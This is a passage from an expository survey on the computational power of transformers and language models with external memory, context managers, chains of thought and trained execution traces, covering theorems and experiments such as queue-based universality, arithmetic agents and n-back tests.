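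| Summaries (Brösamle and Eckstein) | 300 | 2 million | Depth and width, with the log of the space |

PENCIL, a method that Yang, Srebro and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes reasoning in nested pieces. The model marks off a stretch of reasoning and its result, and the method then deletes the reasoning from the window and keeps the result. This also keeps the window proportional to the space the computation uses, but the proof needs numerical precision that grows slowly with that space.

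Brösamle and Eckstein tested summaries on very hard Sudokus. They trained small transformers to imitate a search program that fills in digits and backtracks when it gets stuck. Six-layer models that summarised learned the method well. Six-layer models that kept everything in the window did badly on long searches, even when trained on searches of that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference.

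A larger model that used summaries was trained only on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens to solve in a single log. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which required between one and nine million tokens. The model could reason for so much longer than in training because a harder Sudoku needs more steps but no more space. This method would not work on a problem whose state keeps growing, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. A summary also has to include everything the rest of the computation will need, which is easy to specify for a Turing machine or a Sudoku solver but much harder for an open-ended argument.

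### Models that cannot look back

Recurrent networks take a new step at every token, so they can follow the five cups with a small state. State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a state of fixed size from token to token, but their simpler update rules let chips process a whole text in parallel during training. The simpler rules also limit what these models can compute. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that common state-space models, like transformers, can only solve problems in TC⁰ in a single pass.

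Both kinds of model have trouble with retrieval. Suppose a model reads a phone book with 1,000 names and ten-digit numbers and then has to give the number for one name. The numbers alone contain about 33,000 bits. A state of 1,000 activations with 16 bits each holds only 16,000 bits, so the model can't store all the numbers. The same limit means that a machine needs n bits of memory to copy n bits it can't reread. If the question came before the phone book, the model would only have to remember one name until it appeared. A transformer can look up the number even when the question comes last, because the whole phone book is still in its window.

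A recurrent model with fixed precision remains a finite-state machine however long a chain of thought it writes. It reads each token it writes only once, and afterwards the token affects the model only through its state.

Samy Jelassi and colleagues tested trained models in 2024 on copying and on looking up numbers in a phone book. Transformers did much better than Mamba models, even those with several times as many parameters. The counting argument can't fully explain this gap. The largest Mamba model carries about five million numbers from token to token, which is more than enough room for the few thousand bits of digits in a 100-entry phone book. The difficulty was more likely in storing each entry so that the model could find it again.

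In 2024, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network whose state grows only slowly with the input fails at some simple retrieval tasks, even with a chain of thought. Adding a single attention layer removes this limit, and the network can then solve every problem in P with a long enough chain. A search tool works equally well. The network writes a search pattern, and an external program copies the matching part of the earlier text to the end, where the network can read it again.

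## What a fixed model gains from the software that manages its context

A search tool that copies old text to the end of a recurrent network's input is a simple context manager. Deployed transformers need a context manager too, because some texts are longer than their maximum context window. Cui and colleagues argue that the choice of manager has more effect than the transformer on what the whole system can compute.

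### One system or a family of models

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as three fixed parts: a transformer with a window of at most N tokens, a decoding rule, and a context manager. The context manager also stores the text, which is the only thing in the system that can grow.

Most proofs that transformers are universal do not describe a fixed model with software managing its context. The window grows with the text in the proofs by Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Jiang and colleagues, and with the space used in the proof by Li and Wang. Cui and colleagues therefore classify all these results as theorems about scaling families. They compare them with a 1972 theorem by John Savage, which shows that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n some circuit with about T(n)² gates solves it for inputs of length n. Savage's theorem does not make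 any single circuit universal.

The comparison suits some of the theorems better than others, because a circuit for longer inputs has more gates, whereas many transformers can run on a longer text with exactly the same weights. In the first version of *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, from April 2023, Akhlaghpour wrote that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer. He corrected this (Akhlaghpour, 2024) after learning that a transformer has no built-in maximum length, although it may perform badly on very long texts. He also accepts raising the precision as needed, which he compares to switching to a computer with more memory.

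By that standard, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is one system with expandable memory, but Brösamle and Eckstein's is still a family of systems because it needs new weights for a longer window. Akhlaghpour was unconvinced by most published proofs. He judged that five of the sixteen papers he examined wrongly claimed universality and that eight had changed the transformer in critical ways. He was writing before Jiang and colleagues published their proof for softmax attention.

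Cui and colleagues are right about deployed models, since users can't lengthen the window when they need to. But the theorems are useful as resource bounds however one classifies them. Li and Wang's theorem, for example, gives the window size a task needs if all of its working memory must fit in the window.

### Summaries that replace old text

Suppose a model with a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 has to check whether a string has the form x#x, where x is a string of bits. A pushdown machine can't do this task. How much of it the system can do depends on the software that manages the model's context.

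One common kind of manager fills the context window with text, has the model summarise it, and replaces the text with the summary. It then refills the window from the rest of the input. Cui and colleagues note that the coding tools Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all have a command for compressing the context this way.

Once text leaves the window, the system retains only what the summary records. It is therefore a finite-state machine with about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, like the fixed-window model in Viriyasuthee's proof. It can recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that finite-state machines recognise.

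In the equality task, as in copying, the system has to distinguish every possible first half. There are more strings of 16,700 bits than possible contents of the window, so the system must confuse some of them, however good the summaries are. A window of a million tokens would raise the limit only to about 16.6 million bits.

Such a system also can't check arbitrarily long sums if the two numbers and their total arrive one after another, because it would have to remember the whole first number before reading the second. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries don't have this limit because their window can grow.

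### A queue that keeps its length

A different manager treats the stored text as a queue. At each step, it gives the model the first N tokens, adds the model's new token at the back and deletes one token from the front, so the queue stays as long as the original input. Cui and colleagues prove that a system of this kind has exactly the power of a linear-space Turing machine, and that a window of two tokens is enough.

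One half of the proof, like the easy half of Li and Wang's, uses a Turing machine that keeps the queue on n cells. For the other half, Cui and colleagues show that a small transformer can carry out any rule that turns two tokens into one. When the tokens differ, one attention head gives a mixture of about 73% of the first token and 27% of the second, and another head gives the reverse. The feedforward layer recovers both tokens from these mixtures, then looks up the output using a separate unit for each possible pair. The weights and precision depend only on the size of the vocabulary, not on the length of the input.

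Two tokens at a time are enough for the equality task, although the method is slow. Take the string 01#01 followed by an end marker, which makes six tokens. At each step, the model copies the front token to the back and changes it if the next token requires it. A token can carry a tick or a message as well as its symbol. Since the model can copy a message from the second token onto the first, messages travel left, and from the left end they go round to the right end. The check works as follows:

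1. A message starts at the end marker and travels left to the first bit without a tick. The model ticks that bit, a 1, and the message now carries it.
2. The message travels on past the # to the first bit without a tick on the other side. That bit is also a 1, so the model ticks it.
3. The message continues round to the end marker and sets off again. This time it picks up a 0 and finds a matching 0.
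4. On the third trip it finds no bits without ticks on either side, so the model accepts the string. It would have rejected the string if two bits had differed or if one half had run out first.

The message moves one place for every five tokens the model writes, so each trip takes 30 tokens and the whole check takes 90. For halves of 500 bits, the check would take about 500 million tokens, but the queue would never hold more than 1,002.

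The fixed length also limits the system. The machine that adds 1 to 111 needs a fourth cell for its answer, 1000. The model can make room by packing two digits into one token, but with a fixed vocabulary, packing can increase capacity by only a constant factor.

### Two tokens at a time

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by letting the model write up to two tokens per step, so the queue can grow when the simulated machine needs a new cell. The stored text ends with a marker. When the head moves onto it, the model writes a blank followed by a new marker, and otherwise it writes one token. If the model could write only one token per step, the system would have only the power of a linear-space machine.

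This type of queue is called a Lag system, and Hao Wang proved in 1963 that such systems are universal. Schuurmans and colleagues gave a more direct proof that handles the tape head explicitly. Moving the head left is easy because messages travel left, and it takes about 2n tokens for a queue of length n. Moving it right takes about n³ tokens. A fast message circles the queue, and each time it completes a circle, a slow marker moves one place to the left. After almost n circles, the marker has reached the cell just to the right of the head, and the model can move the head there. With 1,000 tokens in the queue, a single move to the right would take about a billion tokens, or almost four months at 100 tokens a second.

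To test the idea on an existing model, they converted a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They then wrote one system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Cui and colleagues suggest a variation in which the model outputs only one token per call. The manager shows the model the same two tokens twice, with a different control token each time, to get the two output tokens separately.

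Schuurmans and colleagues call the language model "unaided". It has no help with its choices, but something still has to show it the front of the queue and put its output at the back, which isn't how language models normally generate text. They acknowledge that the procedure "might seem peculiar" for a model trained to continue the text in its window.

### A store the model can read and write

Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that an ordinary language model can run a universal Turing machine if it has an external memory. The model was Flan-U-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the memory was a dictionary, a list of values stored under names. One entry held the next prompt. The software went through the same loop at every step:

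1. It fetched the prompt and filled in the symbol under the tape head.
2. It sent the prompt to the model.
3. It carried out the assignments in the reply, such as writing a 0 in the current cell, adding 1 to the head's position and choosing the next prompt.

Each of the machine's 15 states had its own prompt, which began with worked examples of if-statements and ended with the rule for that state. In state A, for example, the rule was to write 1, move right and stay in state A if the symbol was 1, and otherwise to write 0, move right and go to state B. The model had to reply with the correct action.

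With 15 states and two symbols, there are 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 prompts are possible. Schuurmans checked them all. The software always chose the model's most probable output, so each prompt always produced the same reply, and 29 correct replies guarantee a correct simulation of any length. The model never received the tape, the head's position or any record of earlier steps, so its input could not grow as the simulation ran.

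Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other language models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle "if, then, otherwise" instructions, so the prompts used only "if, then". A larger memory wouldn't have solved these problems with following rules.

The equality task is straightforward with a store of this kind. The software keeps two positions, i and j. It moves j along the string until the model detects a #. Then the model compares the symbols at i and j, and if they match, the software adds 1 to both. For 01#01, this takes three calls to find the # and three for the comparisons, the last confirming that both halves have ended. For halves of 500 bits, it takes 1,002 calls.

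| Manager | What grows | Power of the whole system | Checking x#x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises old text | Nothing | A finite-state machine at most | Impossible beyond about 16,600 bits per half |
| Queue, one token per step | Nothing after the input | Linear-space machine | About 500 million tokens for 500-bit halves |
| Queue, up to two tokens per step | The queue | Turing machine | The same method works |
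| Readable and writable store | The store | Turing machine | 1,002 calls for 500-bit halves |

### A fixed transformer on ever longer texts

Instead of using software to manage the context, one can put everything in the window and let the window grow. Qiao and colleagues studied this approach for a transformer whose weights and precision stay the same.

The argument about fixed precision uses problems in which repeating a piece of text keeps changing the answer. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, each extra "+ 1" gives a different total. A transformer that computes with a fixed number of digits can't distinguish these texts once they are long enough. The codes for token positions come from trigonometric functions, and they start to repeat once rounded. Attention weights can also become so small that they round to zero. In one common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so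 attention spread evenly over 100 million tokens gives every token a weight of zero. Li and Wang's universal transformer avoids the repeating position codes because its code changes with the length of the window.

Unlimited precision doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose two texts of n tokens differ in one token that isn't the last. Qiao and colleagues prove that the outputs of a fixed transformer with L layers can differ by at most

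C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the transformer. The scores in a fixed transformer have a maximum size, so in a long text no token can have much more than an equal share of the attention, which is about 1/n. Each later layer can collect traces of the change from all the earlier positions, which adds a factor of ln n. With two layers, and leaving out C, the bound falls from about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 0.00001 at a million.

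In arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the answer, so the model has to respond to that digit however long the text is. Since the difference in output shrinks towards zero, the right token's lead over the next best one must eventually fall below any fixed margin. A system that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will then make mistakes. Qiao and colleagues also prove a result for systems that always pick the most probable token. If training spreads its results smoothly over the possible weights, it has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length by a fixed step-by-step method.

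These theorems have little bearing on texts of the lengths people use. With 30 layers, and again leaving out C, the bound falls below 1 only for texts longer than 10⁶² tokens. The theorems also assume that attention doesn't get sharper as the text gets longer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' universal transformer multiplies its attention scores by log n.

### An agent that does arithmetic one step at a time

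Qiao and colleagues then prove that a finite-precision transformer can be part of a universal system if it works in a loop with a memory. Their agent has two transformers, a decision module and an execution module, and a memory module that holds a string, initially the input. In each cycle, the decision module reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If not, the execution module works out the next step, and a simple tool writes the result into the memory. Each cycle simulates one step of a Turing machine.

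The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine, so they can't contain the program. The transformers depend on the machine, since their width grows with its numbers of states and symbols, but they don't depend on the length of the input or of the computation. One transformer can do both jobs if the prompt indicates which one to do.

To test the loop's advantage, Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the other, it worked as an agent. For 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, the model first chose the minus sign, and a tool fetched 5 and 1. The model computed 4, and another tool replaced (5 − 1) with 4. The cycle repeated with 2 + 2 × 4 + 3. The tools did no arithmetic, chose no operators and gave no feedback on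 whether a step was right.

The agent did better on long expressions with all three models. At 30 operators, its lead was 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all 1,300 expressions, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.92% to 83.38%:

| Errors by GLM4.5-air | Single answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or cut-off output | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical mistakes | 341 | 126 |
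| Total | 352 | 216 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical mistakes, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from calculating wrongly.

On short expressions, the agent sometimes matched the single answer or did worse. It makes two calls for each operator, and one bad call makes the result wrong. With 30 operators it makes 60 calls, so an error rate of 0.5% per call would make about a quarter of the answers wrong.

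A model answering in one go has to rewrite the remaining expression itself or keep track of which parts it has finished, while the agent's software copies the rest exactly and gives the model two numbers at a time. Extra room probably wasn't why the agent did better, because an expression with 30 operators fits easily into the context window of any of these models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding the right items and avoiding copying errors than about the amount of memory.

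### Deciding what to load

A store outside the window creates extra work, because something has to choose what to bring in. In *Neural Paging*, Chen and Liu (2026) treat the window as a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of items from a larger one. They propose a separate small network, the page controller, that decides which blocks of text to keep, remove and fetch, so the language model doesn't have to use tokens to manage its own memory.

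The choice matters when a task needs several blocks at once. Suppose the manager stores the equality task's two 500-bit halves in blocks of 50 bits. If the window has room for two blocks, it can hold one from each half, and the comparison takes about 20 loads. If it has room for only one, the manager has to load a new block for almost every symbol, a problem known as thrashing, and the comparison takes about 1,000 loads.

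If the future requests are known, the best rule is to remove the block whose next use is furthest away. Chen and Liu simulated 5,000 requests for 64 blocks, with a cache of eight blocks and a set of popular blocks that changed every 500 requests. Even the best rule had to load a block for 12.1% of the requests. The figure was 22.6% for removing the least recently used block, a standard rule that needs no knowledge of the future. It was 57.7% for removing the least frequently used block, because that rule kept blocks that had been popular earlier.

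A learned controller might narrow the gap between the first two figures, but Chen and Liu didn't train one or test the design with a real language model. They show that a model with such a store is universal, but only if the store can return a block by its exact address. Many systems instead search for text with a similar meaning, which doesn't guarantee the right block. In an agent, requests also depend on what the window contained before, so a bad choice can change later requests.

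### Who does the computing

The main objection to all these results is that the universality might come from the software rather than the transformer. If the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the transformer does, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. A useful test is to replace the transformer with one that always outputs the same token. A system whose manager can run any program in the input would still be universal, whereas one whose manager only operates a queue would just fill the queue with copies of that token.

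Keeping the manager simple isn't enough to pass the test. Schuurmans limited the software to finite-state processing so that it would not be the source of the system's universality. But a finite-state controller with a store it can read and write is already a Turing machine, and one with a queue is also universal. Schuurmans's restriction works because the software made the same kinds of substitutions whatever machine the system was simulating, so it didn't contain that machine's rules.

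Cui and colleagues state the condition more carefully. Besides the stored text, their context manager has room for only one window and a fixed number of extra cells. It can do only fixed operations, such as removing a token from the front, adding the model's token at the back and calling the model again, so the model chooses every new symbol.

A fixed network may contribute very little at each step. In Schuurmans's simulation, the prompt already contained both possible actions for the current state, and Flan-U-PaLM only had to choose between them by checking whether the symbol was a 1. A table with 29 entries could have replaced the 540-billion-parameter model. The software stored the tape, updated the head's position and fetched the symbol.

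The controller of any Turing machine is a small table. In Turing's second account of the human computer, the person forgets everything between steps, yet we would still say the person did the calculation. Universality belongs to the person and the paper together, and likewise to the model and its store together.

The division of labour is clearer in Qiao and colleagues' experiment, where the models chose the operators and did the arithmetic while the tools handled exact copying and retrieval. A language model can also follow rules that nobody has written out as a table, which is why people use one as a controller despite its errors.

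No model in these experiments devised the procedure it followed. Schuurmans wrote the 15 state prompts by hand, and Schuurmans and colleagues derived Gemini's 2,027 rules from a published machine. Qiao and colleagues designed the cycle of choosing an operator, computing and replacing. A manager that can run Python would make the system universal immediately, but the model would still have to write the right program.

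## Whether networks learn to use the memory they have

Most universality proofs use weights chosen by hand, which leaves open whether training would find them. A network trained on short inputs may also fail on longer ones. Researchers call the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training "length generalisation".

Training doesn't always find a solution that a network is able to represent, and parity is an example. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that solves the parity problem for strings of any length. Transformers trained on examples can learn to get short strings right, but they do little better than guessing on longer ones.

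### Stacks and tapes in 20,910 models

The largest test of length generalisation comes from DeepMind. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the weakest machine that can do them (finite-state, pushdown, linear-space or Turing), and they wanted to know whether it predicts what trained networks can do. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten runs got right, and they counted 90% as success. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

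| Task | Weakest machine | Recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | With a stack | With a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Finite-state | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Pushdown | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | Linear-space | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | Linear-space | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Linear-space | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
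| Sort a list of five kinds of symbol | Linear-space | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks. The ordinary recurrent network solved all four finite-state tasks and none of the others. Adding a stack let it also solve three of the four pushdown tasks, and the network with a tape solved 11 of the 15. Sorting is an exception to the pattern because it only requires counting how often each symbol occurs, which suits an LSTM.

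The researchers found that, to reverse a string, the controller put every symbol on the stack until the input ended, then took symbols off until the stack was empty. The same rule works for five symbols or 500. A network without a stack has to encode the whole string in its state vector, and training on 40 symbols doesn't teach it to encode 41. On parity, which needs no stack, the controller never put anything on it. The networks with a tape had some help from a built-in jump that could return the head to its starting cell in one step.

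A lack of memory doesn't explain every failure. The tape had plenty of room for multiplication, but the usual method takes about n² steps and the network didn't have that many. The transformer failed at parity, though parity takes only one bit of memory. Delétang and colleagues suspected its position encodings, because positions beyond 40 have codes that the network never received in training. They also concluded that transformers are held back by "not having an extendable memory", but that can't explain the failure at parity. More training data didn't help.

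These transformers had to answer in a single pass, without a chain of thought, so their scores are a poor guide to current language models. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) also objected that the hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas the 2022 networks turned one string into another. They trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to decide whether a string belonged to a given set, for 18 different sets. They again trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

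The broad result was the same. The only task above the finite-state level that any network solved perfectly was deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which needs just a counter. The transformer's best score on parity was 60%. But the LSTM no longer solved sorting, scoring 83% at best. On binary addition it reached 92% by learning the format of a sum, and all its mistakes were on correctly formatted sums with wrong totals.

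One task amounts to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. At least one recurrent network solved it perfectly, so suitable weights exist. But when Butoi and colleagues tuned the networks only on short strings, the average score was 60%. They didn't test stacks or tapes, so their work neither confirms nor weakens the most striking result of 2022.

### What a longer chain of thought can use

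In theory, a chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that a transformer with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary probably can't do this if it must also generalise to longer chains than it was trained on.

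Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A program in it can count how many earlier tokens meet some condition, and can compare or combine such counts. Xinting Huang and colleagues had shown that an idealised learner finds a transformer that works on longer inputs if the task has a program of this kind, and experiments have mostly agreed. The argument about chains of thought has four steps:

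1. A program uses a fixed number of counts, say ten. On an input of 1,000 tokens, each count is at most 1,000 and takes 10 bits.
2. The chain of thought can use only what those counts reveal about the input, which is about 100 bits, plus a little more for the last few tokens. Writing a longer chain doesn't extract any more.
3. The number of possible sets of counts grows only as a power of the input length, so a circuit can contain a table with the final answer for each.
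4. Circuits in TC⁰ can do both the counting and the look-up, so the task is in TC⁰.

The same calculation shows that such a program can't copy a random string of 1,000 bits, even though the whole string is in the context window. The model's way of reading the window retrieves only about a tenth of the information.

This limit is compatible with the universality proof by Jiang and colleagues, whose transformers can also learn to generalise in the same idealised sense. If an input repeats one letter, there is only one input of each length, so a circuit for that length can have the answer built in. For other inputs, the proof relies on special relative position encodings, which, according to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet used to train a language model.

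For a task outside TC⁰, the limit implies only that generalisation keeps failing if the test strings are sufficiently longer than the training strings. A model could still handle strings twice as long as those it was trained on.

### Signposts and a log of changes

Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles to simulating a Turing machine in this setting. The first is copying strings that contain repeats. A transformer can copy by finding where its last few tokens occurred earlier and writing whatever came next. But in 01011, 01 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second. Longer strings can have longer repeats, so no fixed number of preceding tokens is always enough to find the right place. An earlier training scheme called Turing Programs avoided this problem by forbidding repeats, which excludes many inputs.

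The other obstacle is finding the last value written to a cell. If the log has several entries for the same cell, a program that counts can find how many times each value appears but not which came last.

To fix the copying problem, they give every tape cell its own token, called a signpost. The input 1011 becomes 1 c₁ 0 c₂ 1 c₃ 1 c₄, so the model can find a cell by matching its signpost. To fix the other problem, the log records each change with both the old and the new value. For any symbol s, the model then computes

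balance(s) = (1 if the cell started as s, otherwise 0) + changes to s − changes from s

The current symbol has a balance of 1 and all the others have 0. Suppose a cell starts as 1 and changes three times:

| Entry for this cell | Balance of 0 | Balance of 1 | Balance of blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 → blank | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A log of only the new values would contain one 0, one 1 and one blank, and these counts would be the same in any order.

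Each step of the Turing machine takes four tokens: the state, the signpost of the cell under the head, a separator, and the change or a token meaning "keep". When the machine that adds 1 to 1011 begins to carry, the model writes *carry*, c₄, the separator and 1 → 0, then does the same with c₃. It then writes *carry*, c₂, the separator and 0 → 1. The next signpost is always the current one or one of its neighbours. Kraus and colleagues proved that with this format a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at lengths beyond those it was trained on, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time.

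The vocabulary must grow with the tape, since every new cell needs a new signpost with its own vector. A model with a window of N tokens needs at most N/2 signposts, but a longer window would need more, so the construction is a scaling family. Short training inputs would never reach the higher-numbered signposts if the numbering always started at the beginning, so it starts at a random point during training. An input of ten symbols might use c₇₁ to c₈₀.

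The idealised learner is also very different from real training. It receives every possible input and chain up to some length n. It then selects a transformer that predicts every token correctly from a restricted class with finite precision, preferring simple ones. In this class, the influence of one position or signpost on another depends only on the distance between them and vanishes beyond some limit. The theorem guarantees that the selected transformer is correct at longer lengths once n is large enough, but it doesn't give the required n. Real training uses only a sample of the inputs, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the simplest transformer that fits them.

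### Trying the formats on real models

To see how much of this carries over to ordinary training, Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. For parity, the usual chain gives the running answer after every digit, so 0010100 produces E E O O E E E, with E for even and O for odd. The log of changes is E O E. The model only has to alternate between E and O until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. The log worked at twice the training length, while the usual chain failed.

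The second task was to evaluate nested formulas made of *true*, *false*, AND, OR and NOT. Signposts that numbered the parts in the order of evaluation clearly improved accuracy on longer formulas. In the third task, the model tracked five objects through a series of swaps. Signposts alone worked on inputs up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log of changes improved results further.

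A simpler version with only two kinds of object showed what went wrong. Signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes. On longer problems, the main remaining error was updating the state wrongly, which stayed rare only with the log of changes. So each repair addressed its obstacle much as the theory predicts.

These results are for the best three runs of each format, which the researchers chose using problems that included longer ones. When they trained on swap problems up to length 50, only one run of the combined format generalised. They suspect the models needed more training.

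They also tested three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3). After five worked examples, ordinary numbers used as signposts generally helped on the formulas and swaps, especially the longer ones. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without reasoning in text. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". The comments can't have added memory, because the original program already contained every value.

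### Training on a machine's steps

Others have trained models on detailed traces of algorithms. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary programs to generate step-by-step solutions to 18 tasks, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on short problems. The traces unroll every loop, break the work into small steps, and copy out the values each step needs just before that step.

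When adding numbers of varying lengths, some with decimal points, the model got 86.5% of the longest problems right. Two earlier formats did much worse, with 35% for writing the digits in reverse order and 24% for index hints, the forerunner of signposts. Labels therefore don't guarantee success when the rest of the trace is poorly organised.

The researchers then removed each feature of the traces in turn. Without the copied values, accuracy on the longest problems for one task fell from 62% to 30.8%, but for a task that mostly used nearby values it fell only from 90% to 88%. The values were in the window either way, so copying them made them easier for the model to find. Training on one task did little to improve performance on other tasks, even those that used the same type of algorithm.

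A universal computer has to run programs it was not trained on. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to execute a small Turing-complete language called MicroPy. The model learned from randomly generated, mostly meaningless programs whose traces had at most 128 lines. PENCIL, which deletes finished reasoning, kept each input within 4,096 tokens.

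They tested the model on 252 human-written programs that did binary arithmetic on numbers of up to ten bits and solved small logic problems. The longest trace had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit, and the model predicted every token correctly. This is strong evidence that training can find a general interpreter. But the model generalised to more steps, while each step stayed within a familiar size. The researchers also trained only one model, and it can't run a program whose current state doesn't fit in its window.

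The skill can be fragile when the training data leaves out a kind of case. One earlier version of the data had no functions without arguments. On a program that used such a function, the model got seven tokens wrong in 3,544 lines, and the program failed. Another earlier version lacked long lists. When the model had to merge two lists into one of 52 entries, it replaced one object's name with another, although the right name was in the prompt. Both errors disappeared after Xu and colleagues added such cases to the training data.

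In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) keep the whole plan in a store outside the model. At each step, a small transformer receives one block of the store and outputs new blocks, an action and the address of the next block to read. It solved more than 99% of new problems in two puzzles, stacking blocks and sorting pancakes by flipping them. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the task is to move a pile of disks between three pegs, it averaged 92% on problems with up to 15 disks. Most of its errors came from arithmetic on numbers that did not appear in its training.

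Replacing the addresses with a stack removed the need for pointers, and the system then solved problems with up to 20 disks. A 20-disk problem takes over a million moves, but the stack never holds more than about 40 instructions. Before the change, the model had enough storage but failed at the arithmetic it needed to find locations in memory.

### Whether learning is the real limit

Many of these results support the view that learning, rather than memory, limits networks. Transformers fail at parity even though it requires only one bit of memory, and Xu and colleagues removed errors by changing the training data without adding any storage. Someone who holds this view could argue that the universality theorems address the wrong question, since a network's theoretical capacity matters little if training doesn't reach it.

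More training doesn't always help, and it can't overcome the counting limits on a fixed store. In the 2022 comparison, extra data didn't help the networks that failed, but a stack or a tape did. The theorem about chains of thought is one reason to think data might not be enough, at least for an idealised learner. The repair it suggests also changes the memory. A signpost serves as an address, and a log of changes lets the model recover the current value at that address, so text that the model can only add to behaves like an addressable read/write memory. A network can therefore fail to learn a task because its memory is hard to learn to use.

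The experiments also differ in how much the networks had to discover. The stack and tape networks of 2022 learned what to store from only inputs and correct outputs, but on simple tasks such as reversing a string. In the work on traces, researchers chose the algorithm and what the model should write down at each step, so the results show that transformers can learn to follow a procedure, which is easier than devising one. Spelling out the steps may not be necessary, though. Hua and colleagues found that some closed models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, already solved their tasks well without training on these traces.

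## How far memory limits current models in practice

Today's language models have plenty of working memory. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) lists context windows of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5 Pro and just over a million for Gemini 3 Pro, though both companies have since released newer models. Yet the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a window of 200,000 tokens, fails at a puzzle whose entire state fits in 13 bits.

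### Letters from a few steps back

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and has to decide whether each matches the letter n positions earlier. In a 2-back task with the series t, r, k, r, the second r is a match. The person has to remember the last n letters and update the list at every step.

In 2024 Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the n-back task. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its working-memory capacity was about three items, similar to that of people. This is surprising for a transformer, because every letter stays in its context window.

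Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing the wrong task. They gave eight models series of 24 letters and had them name the letter from n steps back before judging whether it matched. Three of the models show the range of results, as the percentage of letters named correctly:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
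|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

The weakest model, Qwen, nearly always named the previous letter, whichever version of the task it was given. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, began the 2-back task correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the series. It became more likely to give 1-back answers when Hu and Lewis planted them in its earlier replies. A psychologist would conclude that a person who made such consistent mistakes had misunderstood the instructions.

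Llama named the right letter 57% of the time even at 10-back, and 72% after seeing worked examples of all the easier versions. The examples can't have given it more storage. Its accuracy at judging matches also rose with the examples, from 72% to 85%, but this measure is less informative because a model that always answered "different" would score 67%.

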